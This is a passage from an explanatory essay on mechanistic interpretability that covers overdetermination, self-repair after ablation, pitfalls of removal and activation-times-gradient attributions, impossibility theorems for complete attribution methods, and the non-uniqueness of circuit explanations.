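The capped sum is an example of what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time makes it seem that neither broke it. Mueller recommends testing groups of units, and activating units that are off as well as removing units that are on. This would distinguish the capped sum from the product. But Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where causes usually add up instead of being fully redundant.

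There is much better evidence for a related problem called preemption, where Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Language models behave like this when later parts compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts about facts and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is swapped for its output on another prompt and later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer could also disrupt later ones, but it was smaller for most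 prompts and layers.

Later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. In one example, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The ablated attention layer's direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance.

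*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same thing for individual attention heads in several model families, on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up as a drop in the final logit. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

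Some of this compensation comes from the model's final normalisation layer rather than from a backup. Ablating a head often makes the residual stream smaller, and because the layer divides the stream by a measure of its size, everything that remains is amplified. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers, though they treat the number as a rough guide. How often the normalisation factor shrinks also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the factor shrank 90.66 percent of the time with resample ablation and every time with zero ablation.

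Other compensation comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), researchers ablated three heads that copy the correct name into a model's answer. Two later heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair, because they suppressed less when there was less copying.

Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the logit by 0.3x. If the response is linear, activation × gradient also gives 0.3x, because the gradient passes through the later component.

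Now suppose that the later unit is a dormant backup. The main unit has an activation of 1 and an output weight of 1. The backup is a ReLU unit that also has an output weight of 1, and its activation is max(0, 1 − 2h), where h is the main unit's activation. The backup is off, so the main unit's activation × gradient is 1, equal to the entire output. But removing the main unit raises the backup's activation to 1 and leaves the output unchanged, so ablation gives the main unit no credit.

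Ablation is the right test of the main unit's importance if the question is whether the output would have been different without that unit. But it's misleading about how the network originally produced the output, since the backup contributed nothing until the main unit was ablated. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the original layer or the compensating circuits should count as responsible for an answer. Rushing and Nanda likewise ask whether a component with a large direct effect is irrelevant or still important when the network fully compensates for its removal.

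McGrath and colleagues suggest looking for an answer in theories of actual causation, which are about what caused a particular event. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses one by Halpern and Pearl, in which an analyst can change one variable while holding others at their actual values. In the example, the analyst would remove the main unit and hold the backup at zero, its actual activation. The output falls to zero, so the main unit counts as a cause. Measuring a direct effect in a language model works in much the same way.

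The dispute may matter less than it seems for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

A unit can also shape an intermediate step without affecting the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and so survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. Mueller found the same problem in a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M. The circuit included a feature for predicting the next item but nothing that explained how the model computed it. Using that feature's activation as the target, instead of the model's answer, revealed earlier features for individual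 numbers, number sequences and increasing sequences. An importance score therefore depends on the choice of output as well as reference.

### What a network does and what it could do

A commenter in an online discussion of steering vectors drew a distinction that helps explain many of these disagreements. An intervention can show how a network works now, or only how someone could make it work. If a steering vector relies on unrealistic combinations of activations, its success is weak evidence of how the network usually produces the behaviour.

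The commenter considered avoiding this by only removing things, but then found a counterexample. With this approach, an analyst could, for example, measure how much of a layer's activation points in some direction and subtract that part. The reasoning was that if nothing new goes in, any effect on the output should come from something the network was using.

Suppose a layer's activation is 10b + c, where b, c and d are perpendicular directions of length 1. The large component along b has no effect on the output. The small component along c adds 1 to it. The direction d isn't present, but later layers would add 2 to the output for each unit of it. Now remove the part of the activation that points along (b − d)/√2. That part is 5b − 5d, and subtracting it leaves

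10b + c − (5b − 5d) = 5b + 5d + c

Removing the direction introduces 5 units of d, and the output rises from 1 to 11. Neither b nor d had any effect on the original output, but an analyst might wrongly conclude from this rise that the removed direction had been lowering the output by 10.

Activation × gradient has the same problem here. It gives a score of −10 to the removed direction and +10 to (b + d)/√2. If the same activation is split along b, c and d instead, the scores are 0, 1 and 0. As with rotation, the total is the same but the individual scores depend on the choice of directions. An analyst using either removal or activation × gradient can therefore confuse what a network does with what it could do, unless the analyst starts with suitable units.

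Restricting interventions to directions that occur in real activations helps only partly. The commenter pointed out that such interventions could still exaggerate features or put information where it wouldn't normally appear.

### Limits of attributions that add up

Making scores add up to the output can make them less useful for answering other questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

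Suppose a user wants to tell which of two ways a model responds to small changes in one feature, such as whether its output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem assumes that the feature can take any value in a small interval around its actual value, and that some of the reference values lie outside that interval. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine either response near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption.

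Under these assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can reliably beat random guessing. If a test detects the first response with probability at least p for every possible model, and the second with probability at least q, then p + q is at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

For example, suppose two models each have a single feature, and both output 0 at the reference value of 0 and 1 at the actual value of 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but one model's output may still be rising at 1 while the other's has already peaked and is falling. The score depends on the output at the distant reference, but the user wants to know how the output changes near the actual input. The gradient measures this for small enough changes.

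Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients did better on some of the tabular data but were close to chance on images. These experiments matter because the theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might have been easier to explain.

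The theorem is about input features. Applying it to internal units would require treating a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network and checking that the assumptions still hold. The theorem still wouldn't cover activation × gradient, which isn't complete for every function, as the product example shows. But when a unit's activation is positive, activation × gradient has the same sign as the gradient, so it shows whether a small increase in the activation would raise the output.

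### Many explanations for one network

Importance scores are often a first step towards explaining how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such explanations are unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network.

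They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed a test in which they changed these steps and checked that the network and the algorithm responded in the same way. There were 159 perfect matches in total.

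As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

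Some of these results are less surprising than they look from the numbers. In the capped sum, each unit alone is a perfect circuit, and so is the pair. Finding a circuit that could perform the task doesn't show that the intact network relied on it. But this doesn't explain the results of the second approach, which intervened on the intact network and still found several algorithms that matched. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

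Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, including a requirement to justify leaving components out, but it's unclear whether any set of tests would narrow the explanations to one.

### Does each score answer its own question?

A pluralist would say that most of these conflicts disappear once people specify their question. The update shows what a reward would strengthen, ablation measures what deleting a neuron would do (even if a backup takes over), and the gradient identifies good places to steer. On this view, differences between the scores aren't worrying because the scores measure different things, like a car's speed and the distance it has travelled.

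Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly, even if that takes many runs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 percent, provided the model's output can't change too quickly.

Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute that seems to support pluralism. Critics of one method for locating concepts in a network argued that its interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Defenders replied that the resulting explanations were still useful for predicting and controlling the network. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side's goals are clear. But this resolution helps only people who want to predict and control the network. An explanation that relies on a dormant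 pathway is still wrong about what the network did.

A specified question can also have more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the standard of explanation, and still found thousands of conflicting explanations. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

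Experiments can resolve some of the disagreements. Removing and restoring units distinguishes the product from the capped sum, and holding a backup at its actual activation shows what the main unit was doing before the intervention. But no experiment can determine whether the units in the uneven capped sum should get 2/3 and 1/3 of the credit or 3/4 and 1/4, because both splits are consistent with every output the network could produce.
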